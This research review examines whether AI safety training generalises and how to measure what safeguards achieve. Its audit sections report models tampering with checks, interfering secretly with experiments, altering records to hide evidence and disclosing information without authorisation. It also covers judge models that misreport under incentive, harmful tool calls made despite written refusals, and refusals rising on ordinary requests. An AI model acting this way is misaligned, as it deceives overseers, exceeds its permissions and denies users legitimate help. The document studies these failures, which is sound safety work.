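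However, seven of those 20 tests measure traits that the training directly rewarded. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.061. On four of those 13, which cover deception, scheming and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, the gain ranges from −0.003 to 0.016. Most of the improvement on those four tests may therefore have come from refusing more often. Refusing can be the right response to a request to deceive someone, but refusals also rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in a sample of everyday conversations.

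The researchers also gave both models an opening instruction to act as a careless and overconfident medical adviser. The standard model's average score on health tests fell by 0.25, and the trait-trained model's fell by 0.12. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model to recognise a certain style of question.

### The health-only experiment

The best evidence that the benefits spread comes from a second run, in which all of the new conversations were about health. The researchers tested the model on 19 sets of questions and tasks unrelated to health. It did better than the standard version on 17, and 14 of those improvements were significant. It did significantly worse on one.

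One of the tests consists of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, for example by tampering with the check. The standard model scored 0.14 for avoiding cheating, and the health-trained model scored 0.40. The health-trained model was also less likely to write deceptive reasoning. Its gain on a general test of misalignment was too small to distinguish from chance.

Criminologists would call this diffusion of benefits, as when patrols on one street also reduce crime on the next. Health was the targeted area, programming was one of the nearby areas, and the standard model was the control. The comparison is clean because the two models had identical material for 95 percent of their training.

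The benefits carried over to new subjects, but not necessarily to new kinds of behaviour. Admitting that one cannot verify a medical study and admitting that one cannot solve a programming task both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their training and tests may share features like this, which they see as part of the explanation for why the benefits carried over. If they are right, training in honesty should help in most situations that call for honesty, but may do little about a danger that takes some other trait to avoid.

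A further experiment showed that the subject matter of the conversations alone did not explain the improvement. The researchers reused the conversations from the first run but rewarded the model for being helpful and following instructions, instead of for the 15 traits. Scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten independent tests they examined, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved scores on seven of them.

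### How often do the benefits carry over?

Neither company's results show that safety training usually spreads in this way. Lindsey (December 2026), who is on the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is judging from experience and gives no rate, but his view deserves weight because he wrote this almost seven months after his own colleagues had published their successes.

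OpenAI's data offer some support for his view. Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 existing OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If good behaviour were a single trait, models that did well on one test would do well on the rest. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a model's score on one does little to predict its score on another. Even two tests for the same fault, cheating on tasks to get a high score, were not strongly correlated.

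Training a model to do better on one test can also improve its results on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, by raising a model's scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to raise scores on several benchmarks at once without damaging the model's general abilities, which may have ruled out methods that worked on only one test.

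### Models that refuse in conversation but comply when using tools

Many safety tests check what a model writes, but AI agents also act through tool calls, which are structured commands that tell other software to, for example, send an e-mail or delete a file. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests as text-only prompts and with tools and an instruction to use them. All eight refused less often in the tool setting, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The table shows four of the models.

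| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools available but told to answer in words | Refused when told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

These models look about equally safe when tested only in conversation. Llama-3.1-8B scores slightly better than Gemma-4-12B in conversation but refuses far less often with tools. Just making tools available lowered every model's refusal rate, even when the instructions asked for an answer in words.

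Some of the gap may come from how Rodríguez and colleagues measured it. They used a second AI model to judge whether written replies were refusals, but for tool use they checked whether the tested model had issued the relevant command. The instructions also differed between the two settings. Where possible, the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results. But other studies also found a gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found a gap that in some cases reached 66 percent of the requests a model had refused in chat.

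A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a harmful tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. An evaluator who read only the text would count each of these as a success for the safeguard.

None of this shows that safety training moved harm from conversation into tool use. Showing that would require comparing harmful tool calls before and after the training, and Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage of training produced the gap. *Before Retrieval Begins* comes closer to such a comparison. In a small pilot, the researchers trained several models on 80 written refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary exchanges, none of which included tool calls. Three of the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still carried out at least 94.9 percent of harmless ones, so the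 benefit extended to tool use. The same training damaged other models. Two stopped using tools even for harmless requests, and another produced repetitive nonsense.

Anthropic's experience also suggests a gap in what safety training covered. Kutasov and colleagues took conversations in which users made harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, leaving the users' words unchanged. The tools were of no use for the requests, but mixing these conversations into training made the model improve faster on the blackmail-type dilemmas. The effect was small but significant.

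### A safety instruction in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports something closer to an intervention causing harm where people aren't measuring it. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each one, ten AI agents played residents of a closed facility whose supervisor made increasingly coercive demands. Fukui varied how many agents were instructed to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

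In English, a measure of group dysfunction fell by 1.84 standard deviations as more agents received the instruction. In Japanese, the same measure rose by 0.77 standard deviations, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". The instruction had the expected benefit in eight of the 16 languages and made no difference or made matters worse in the other eight.

If these results held for real products, a company that tested a safety instruction only in English and then used it everywhere could increase harm in Japanese while its own figures improved. The instruction would have caused harm that the company did not measure, although it would not have moved that harm from English speakers to Japanese speakers, as burglary can move from one street to another.

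It is too early to draw that conclusion. Fukui added the safety instruction to the agents' prompts and did not train the models, so the study did not directly test safety training. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke another language, and this mixture could itself have affected them. The measure of dysfunction also depends on keywords and punctuation. It combines the shares of remarks with sexual content, with protective language and with private thoughts, which the agents mark with brackets or asterisks. The score can therefore rise because agents write more asides, even if nobody in the simulation comes to more harm.

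The Japanese result was also specific to one model. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all of them, but the reversal in Japanese did not. At a minimum, this suggests that evaluators should test a safeguard in each language in which people will use it.

### Open-ended auditing

A held-out test can cover only situations that somebody has thought of. In open-ended auditing, researchers search for new situations in which a model behaves badly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) audited models from six companies this way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

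The researchers first guessed where an agent might do harm, for example while helping a founder close down a failing company. They turned this into a simulated workplace with documents, colleagues and a history. An AI auditor then ran the simulation, playing the other characters and responding to what the tested model did. The researchers read the transcripts, adjusted the scenario and tried again. When they found a clear case of misconduct, they stopped changing the scenario and ran it 20 times with each model. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, read each transcript and classified the result.

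| Scenario | What the judge counted | Highest count | Models with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research agent objects to an experiment | Secret interference | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 10 of 12 |
| A founder wants to hide a payment to himself | Changes to company records that could hide evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 2 of 13 |
| An assistant believes that a published safety claim is false | Unauthorised disclosure outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 6 of 13 |

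In many runs of the first scenario, a model also stopped or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 8 of 20 runs, although its rate was zero in Anthropic's earlier tests for blackmail and similar misconduct. A rate of zero on one set of dilemmas is therefore weak evidence about behaviour on another. The result does not show that safety training moved misconduct into situations the tests don't cover, because the new scenario involves a different and arguably milder fault, and no one ran it on a version of Opus 4.5 without that training.

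These counts are not estimates of prevalence, which is how often something happens in ordinary use. The overall rate of misconduct depends on how common each situation is as well as on how the model behaves in it:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_s P(s) \times P(\text{misconduct} \mid s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the share of the model's work that takes place in situation $s$. An audit estimates the second term for a few situations that researchers chose because the model behaved badly in them. Secret interference in 11 of 20 runs, for example, is a rate of 55 percent. At that rate, there would be 5.5 incidents per million tasks if an agent met such a situation once in every 100,000 tasks, and 5,500 if it met one in every 100. Lynch and colleagues' audit provides no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, or about situations the search did not reach.

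The counts are not a fair ranking of the models either. The researchers developed the first scenario mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the details that produced interesting failures. Another model might have done just as badly in a version adapted to it. Twenty runs are also too few to estimate the rates precisely. For 11 cases out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 74 percent, and a model with no cases could still have a true rate of up to 16 percent in that scenario.

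The judge may make mistakes too. Lynch and colleagues showed AI judges transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6 percent of cases when told that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7 percent when the consequence was reversed. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1 percent of cases under the first condition. A stricter definition of following an instruction reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 percent, mostly because it then declined to give a usable answer.

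Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared versions of their scenarios that do not favour any one company's models. An evaluator could run these scenarios on a model with and without a safeguard, provided developers kept them out of training.

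## Where does misuse go when an AI company blocks it?

Most misuse starts with a person, and a safety-trained model's refusal does not change what that person wants. AI companies publish a lot about the people they stop but very little about what those people do next. Records from outside the companies show that cyberattacks increased sharply in autumn 2026, but not whether blocked users contributed. The best measurements of how often blocked people turn to alternatives come from outside AI. When adult websites blocked visitors from US states that required age checks, about four-fifths of the blocked viewing continued by other means.

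### What companies report

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members check whether their safeguards against serious misuse work. Developers examine how easily people can get around the safeguards, whether one safeguard backs up another, and how they perform in different settings. These checks cover only the developer's own system, so a company could do well on all of them without knowing where any refused users went.

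Some companies also publish threat reports about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the closure of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose website contained copied academic work. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. A centre like that can keep publishing after it loses ChatGPT.

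OpenAI also tries to judge what each campaign achieved. It concluded that the Burke Institute campaign had probably reached fairly small audiences. Audience size is closer to an outcome than the number of bans is, but this estimate describes the campaign before the ban, not what its operators did afterwards.

A count of bans is ambiguous for the same reasons as the weight of seized drugs. It can rise because more people are misusing the service, because the company is looking harder, or because it has widened its rules. It also doesn't show how many people are involved, since one fraudster can lose ten accounts and a single account that resells access may serve a hundred customers. Counts of refusals have a similar flaw, because someone who rewords a request five times and fails each time adds five to the total. The number of campaigns a company disrupts doesn't show how many others are on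 its service.

### Five possible destinations

Someone whom a company blocks has five main options, and the company's records do not distinguish well between them.

| Where the person goes | What the company sees | Who could observe any further misuse |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | The person disappears | Nobody, if the model runs on the person's own computer; otherwise the firm that hosts it |
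| A reseller of access to the same model | The person disappears, but similar requests arrive through another account | The same company |
| A competitor's model | The person disappears | The competitor |
| Another feature of the same product | Fewer violations in the feature with the safeguard | The same company, if it monitors the other feature |
| Nowhere, because the person gives up | The person disappears | There is none to observe |

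A company can't tell from its own data whether a person it blocked has given up or moved to an open-weight model or a competitor. Misuse that stays on the company's own servers is easier to study. The company could look for new accounts that behave like the ones it has just banned and publish the share of banned users who seem to have come back.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's defences, which lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These resellers sell unauthorised access to a model's API, the connection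 through which other software uses the model.

These are two of the five destinations. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that some of them use open-weight models such as the Chinese DeepSeek.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean an equal rise in total attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable increase in cyberattacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws vendors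 were finding. Some of the attackers the NCSC described may have already been active and adopted new tools. Victims also take time to discover and report break-ins.

Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) puts reports of unauthorised access below 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September and 830 for 1 to 16 October. The daily average rose from about ten in September to about 52 in those 16 days.

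The number of attacks probably grew by less than that, because when someone breaks into a cloud service, every company that stores customers' data there may have to report a leak. One attack in November, on a service called KARTE, affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The same article cites a private survey by the MM Research Institute, which counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at outside providers. The survey and the commission evidently count different things, so the survey's lower figure isn't evidence that attacks subsided. The commission's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, but gives no number.

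Security companies' caseloads mostly show the same trend. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms that respond to attacks, insure against them or supply technology. Most reported dramatic increases in October, often between 30 and 100 percent. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7's total rose 41 percent, but its number of severe incidents stayed level.

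Caseloads are a poor measure when firms can't take new cases. Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first six months of the year. Those victims are missing from its caseload, and any who called three other firms are counted three times in the industry's total of requests for help.

### Growth or displacement?

These figures show growth in cyberattacks, but a total of this kind cannot show displacement from one AI model to another. A breach register counts a break-in whichever model the attacker used. If someone loses access to a closed model in August, switches to an open-weight one and breaks into the same number of companies in October, the total is unchanged. Displacement would appear as a change in the mix of tools attackers use, whether or not the total changed.

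The NCSC's account describes the mix of models attackers use now but not what they used before. Some may have moved to open-weight models after being banned by a company, while others may have chosen them from the start because they cost less.

To find out where misuse goes, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used and how they got access to it, starting before a safeguard changed. Suppose that in the month before a company tightens its rules, they trace 100 attacks to its model and 50 to open-weight models. Afterwards they trace 20 to the company's model, 80 fewer than before, and 200 to open-weight models, 150 more. If every attacker who left the company's model switched to an open-weight one and kept attacking at the same pace, 80 of the 150 additional attacks moved and 70 are growth. But the counts would be the same if those attackers had all stopped and newcomers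 had carried out all 150.

Monthly totals cannot narrow that range. To narrow it, companies would have to share data from banned accounts, such as payment details or server addresses, with investigators of later attacks. They would also need to publish the dates of large bans, so that researchers could compare the change in attacks after each ban with the change in a type of attack the ban could not have affected.

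### Sexualised images and Grok

Misuse of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, may have moved within the same product when X restricted it, or at least the restrictions left a gap. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in public posts to undress people in photographs. On 9 January 2026, X limited such image requests to paying subscribers, and a few days later it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

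The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that before the limits took effect, Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. Both estimates rely on images that Grok posted publicly, so they are a useful baseline for X's feed but not for images that people made in private.

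The surge of sexualised images on X subsided after the limits took effect. But when Reuters reporters asked the chatbot directly for sexualised images of real people later in January, it still complied with most of their requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests. For people who wanted such images, the easiest alternative was therefore probably another part of the same product or a specialised app, rather than a leading competitor.

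It is unclear whether people turned to private requests because the public route had closed, or had been making such images in private all along, in which case the limits left that harm untouched. xAI, which develops Grok, could check by comparing the number of private requests before and after the change. Either way, the limits probably did some good, because public posting humiliates the person in the picture in front of a large audience. But an image made in private can still reach that audience later, on X or elsewhere.

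### Age checks on adult websites

Researchers have measured substitution much more directly for age limits. In January 2023, a Louisiana law began requiring websites with substantial adult content to verify visitors' ages, and 17 other states passed similar laws over the next two years. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied how people responded, using data on Google searches for the largest site that complied, the largest that did not, adult content in general, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be somewhere else.

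Their method, called synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison state. Researchers take states without the law and give each a weight, so that the weighted average follows the treated state closely before the law. The effect in month $t$ is then the gap that opens afterwards:

$$\text{effect}_t = Y_{\text{treated},t} - \sum_j w_j\,Y_{j,t}$$

Here $Y$ is the level of searches and $w_j$ is the weight of comparison state $j$. Lang and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices, so that the result would not depend on any single choice.

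Lang and colleagues found that three months after the laws, searches for the compliant site were down 51 percent and searches for the non-compliant one were up 48.1 percent. The two percentages have different bases, so their similar size doesn't show that nearly everyone switched. If the compliant site began with 100 searches and the other with 40, the first lost 51 and the second gained only about 19.

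The study also measures searches, which may not lead to visits. *Age verification and public adaptation*, a later version of the study, compares search interest with estimates of web traffic from 2020 to 2025 and finds that the two rise and fall together. That relationship could weaken once a site blocks visitors from a state, because people may search for it and fail to get in. If a VPN makes a user in Louisiana appear to be in a state without the law, Google may count the search in that state, which would exaggerate the fall in Louisiana and add searches to the states used for comparison.

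*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids much of this by following the browsing of individual people. By then 25 states had such laws, and several prominent sites, including Pornhub, had responded by restricting access for everyone in those states, including adults. The table divides up every 100 hours that people spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions.

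| What happened to the viewing | Hours | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| It was on sites that never restricted access | 50 | Untouched |
| It continued through VPNs | 30 | Displacement to another method |
| It moved to sites that had not restricted access | 10 | Displacement to another place |
| It stopped | 10 | Prevented |

If we count only the sites that closed, the laws removed 50 of the 100 hours of viewing, but the real reduction was 10 hours. Half of the viewing was never within the laws' reach, a gap in coverage that would call for enforcement against the sites that ignored the law. According to Brown and colleagues' figures, viewing on those sites grew from 50 hours to 60, or 20 percent. That is well below the 48 percent rise in searches that Lang and colleagues found, perhaps because they looked at a single site and measured searches rather than time.

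Neither result shows what happened to minors, whom the laws are meant to protect. Google's data do not identify a searcher's age, so a 10 percent fall among all users is compatible with a large fall among 14-year-olds or none.

The same uncertainty applies to AI companions. In November 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. There seems to be no good public evidence of where they went. Some may have moved to general chatbots, some to smaller companion apps with fewer protections, and some may have claimed to be adults. A survey of teenagers that began before the change and covered all these services would help, as would browsing data like Brown and colleagues', if the panel included minors whose parents had consented.

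### Marginal uplift

How much a block can achieve depends on the model's marginal uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the alternatives. Researchers estimate this uplift by giving people a task and varying the tools they may use.

Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio that compares people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary tools. They recommend three groups: people using a search engine and other common resources, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. Without the AI-only group, a researcher could not tell whether people and the AI system achieved something together or people merely passed on the system's answer.

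Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept such a task only after it had predicted performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in that performance, which could leave up to three quarters unexplained. They also find that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have too few participants, lack necessary control groups and use methods too different to compare.

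A study of displacement also needs a group with every AI model except the one in question. Suppose that 10 percent of people complete a task with ordinary tools, 30 percent with the best open-weight model and 40 percent with a new company's model that has no safeguards. Compared with ordinary tools, the new model has an uplift of 4. Compared with the open-weight model, its marginal uplift is

$$\frac{40\%}{30\%} \approx 1.3$$

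If everyone whom the company blocks turns to the open-weight model, the block prevents 10 completed tasks per 100 people and not 30.

Detecting small differences of this kind takes large studies. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95 percent chance of finding the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. A study needs about 30 people per group to detect a rise from 10 to 50 percent, but about 600 per group to detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent.

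The ratio can mislead when hardly anyone succeeds without the model. If nobody in the control group completes the task, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. With ten people per group, one lucky success in the group using the model would produce that result, so researchers should also report the difference in success rates.

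Success rates also leave out speed. The NCSC found that the tools behind the recent attacks gave the typical attacker no new capability, but worked faster and more thoroughly, and cost little to run at scale. An experienced attacker in a trial might succeed with or without the tools, so the measured uplift would be 1, yet use them to attack fifty organisations a week instead of two. A trial should therefore record how many targets each participant gets through. It should also record what participants do after a refusal if they are free to look for another tool.

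### Is blocking pointless if substitutes exist?

Critics of safeguards argue that if an attacker can download an equally capable model, a block only inconveniences honest users. An article in Lawfare gives this argument some support. It describes an independent evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured cyber-security tasks, though it was released only one to two months after them.

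But the same evaluation found that Kimi was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities that matter most in a serious attack. Some attacks fail when attackers have to use a weaker model. Even a lag of a few months can help if defenders use it to repair their systems. They may not do this often, since the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses that organisations could have fixed earlier.

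Inconvenience also stops some people. One-fifth of the viewing on restricted adult sites ended even though free alternatives were a click away. Brown and colleagues' figures come from a habit that takes little determination, and a criminal with money at stake would probably give up less often. But setting up an open-weight model to run an attack is also harder than finding another video.

A substitute can be more harmful than the original, as when people turned from OxyContin to heroin. Similarly, someone blocked by an AI company that keeps records and can alert the police may move to a model that nobody monitors. A company might sometimes learn more by quietly watching an account than by closing it, but it would then be helping a person it believed to be dangerous.

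The argument from substitutes has a further weakness when several companies rely on it. Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as the new company's in the earlier example, also without safeguards. If only one company blocked the task, 40 percent of people would still complete it with the other's model, so either company can correctly say that blocking alone would achieve nothing. If both blocked it, the share would fall to 30 percent. Each company's marginal uplift is 1, so an evaluator who assessed them one at a time would find no harm from either, even though together they account for 10 completed tasks per 100 people.

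## What should an outcome audit of an AI safeguard count?

An outcome audit examines whether harm in the world changed, while most audits of AI safeguards examine things that are easier to observe. The auditor therefore has to find out what happened to users who left for another service after a chatbot refused their requests. The company loses track of these users. If one of them had told the chatbot that they were thinking about suicide, the company may never learn whether they survived.

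### Procedures, test results and outcomes

An audit of procedures checks whether a company took the steps it promised or a rule requires, such as consulting doctors or testing a model before release. An audit of test results checks how well the model performed. In an outcome audit, the auditor tries to find out whether fewer people came to harm. A company can do well on procedures and tests without reducing harm, just as Border Patrol sectors could meet their Missing Migrant Program targets no matter how many people died.

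OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains material for the first two kinds of audit. It describes a five-step process for defining, measuring and reducing risks, and the work of more than 170 clinicians, which included writing ideal replies and rating the model's. An auditor could check this account against contracts and meeting notes. The paper also gives scores for the model's replies to people in distress, but no figures on injuries or deaths.

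Outsiders can audit test results too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked VERA-MH against human judgement. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how well chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, and anyone can repeat it. But test results may not match what users see, because researchers often query a model through its API, which may lack some of the consumer app's safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the two.

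### From exposure to injury

Harm from an AI system usually develops through a series of events, and an auditor can count events at any stage. The table shows these stages for chatbots and suicide. In the table, "attempt" means an attempt to get harmful help from the chatbot. Suicide attempts belong under "real-world act".

| Link | What happens | What an auditor misses by stopping there |
|---|---|---|
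| Exposure | A person at risk of suicide uses the chatbot | Whether the conversation turns to suicide |
| Attempt | The person asks for help with self-harm or seeks encouragement | Whether the chatbot provides it |
| Model response | The chatbot helps, refuses or suggests a crisis line | What the person does next |
| Real-world act | The person harms themselves, contacts someone or does neither | How badly they are hurt |
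| Injury | The person is injured or dies | Whether the same thing would have happened without the chatbot |

Counting only deaths also has a drawback. If deaths fall, an auditor cannot tell from the total whether the chatbot's replies improved or fewer people in crisis used it. To explain the change, the auditor needs data on the earlier steps, such as how many people in crisis use the chatbot and how it replies to them.

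Most published figures concern the model's response. To convert them into deaths, let $N$ be the number of people at risk who discuss suicide with the chatbot in a year. A safeguard lowers the share who receive a poor reply from $q_0$ to $q_1$. The chance of dying within the year is $d_{\text{poor}}$ after a poor reply and $d_{\text{good}}$ after a good one. Then

$$\text{deaths prevented} = N \times (q_0 - q_1) \times (d_{\text{poor}} - d_{\text{good}})$$

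Suppose a million people are at risk and a safeguard cuts the share who get a poor reply from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, so 65,000 more people get a good one. If poor replies cause one additional death per 1,000 people who receive them, the safeguard prevents 65 deaths. At one per 10,000 it prevents six or seven, and if replies make no difference it prevents none. A company can estimate the number of people at risk and the change in poor replies from its own logs. Estimating how many deaths poor replies cause requires knowing what happened to people afterwards, and there seems to be no good published estimate.

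The formula also treats everyone at risk the same. If the remaining poor replies go mostly to the people in greatest danger, for example because they have the longest conversations, the safeguard prevents fewer deaths than the formula implies.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published these figures for suicide and self-harm in October 2025, after an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT:

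| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| Replies in real use that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines | Down an estimated 65% |
| Compliance on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored automatically | 91%, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
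| Undesired answers in difficult conversations, as judged by clinicians | 52% fewer than GPT-4o, an older model |

The first two rows measure exposure and the others measure the model's response. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share had still been only 0.15 percent, about 1.35 million people a week would have been having such conversations.

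That estimate is sensitive to small errors. If 1,500 in a million users show these signs, a classifier that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods change.

OpenAI chose the test conversations behind the 91 percent score because they were likely to make the model fail, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The remaining 9 percent is therefore not the share of people in crisis who get a bad reply. The 65 percent reduction comes from ordinary use, but OpenAI did not publish the rate before or after. It also did not separate failures by severity. A reply that omits a crisis line and one that encourages someone to die both fall short of full compliance, so the number of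 failures could drop sharply while the worst ones continued.

Clinicians disagree about what a good reply is. When OpenAI asked them to judge whether replies were desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. A compliance score therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, which are one reasonable view among several.

The February update announced new tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new figures for prevalence or compliance. In November 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still cited the 0.15 percent estimate from a year earlier.

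### What the states allege

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it, and that users can easily get around some of its safeguards.

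Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and tests. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. It also cites researchers who posed as teenagers and received dangerous advice. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on the mental health lawsuits against it, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

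The lawsuits and OpenAI's scores are compatible. Even if only 1 percent of replies were poor, about 13,500 out of 1.35 million people would receive one each week. A single death in which ChatGPT played a part is not enough to determine how often such deaths happen or whether an update has made them rarer. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they probably do not need to prove that suicide rates rose.

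The suits also provide little evidence about current safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern incidents before that release. The states replied that it was far from clear the new version was less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had reported that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

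Counting lawsuits does not give the number of deaths, because the same death can appear in a family's suit and in those of several states. The eight October suits share long identical passages. In *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, Opsahl (2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites earlier suits by parents. Florida's complaint also draws on parents' suits.

Some allegations concern what happened after the model replied. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025, had told ChatGPT of specific and imminent plans and that OpenAI never alerted the authorities, according to The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). A test of the model's replies would not detect such a failure. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature added since then that lets adults name someone for the company to notify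 if the user may need support. The number of notifications would be another output metric, so an auditor would also want to know whether the contact reached the person in time and whether some users stopped confiding in the chatbot because it might tell someone.

### Research on whole populations

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarises one of the largest surveys of harm from chatbots, which covers 3,466 US adolescents. In the survey, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0 percent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are alarming, but they rely on what adolescents remember and how they understood the question. They also measure the chatbot's response, not what the adolescents did afterwards.

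The denominator is also unclear. The review gives these figures as shares of adolescents, and says that just over 60 percent of the sample used chatbots. Florida's complaint appears to cite the same survey, but gives the figures as 15 and 13 percent of teenagers who use chatbots. If Florida is right, 14.7 percent of users would be about 9 percent of all the adolescents surveyed.

News reports are even less useful for estimating a rate. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles about 36 cases, including psychosis and suicide. Journalists learn of only some cases, and which ones they cover depends on lawsuits and families willing to talk.

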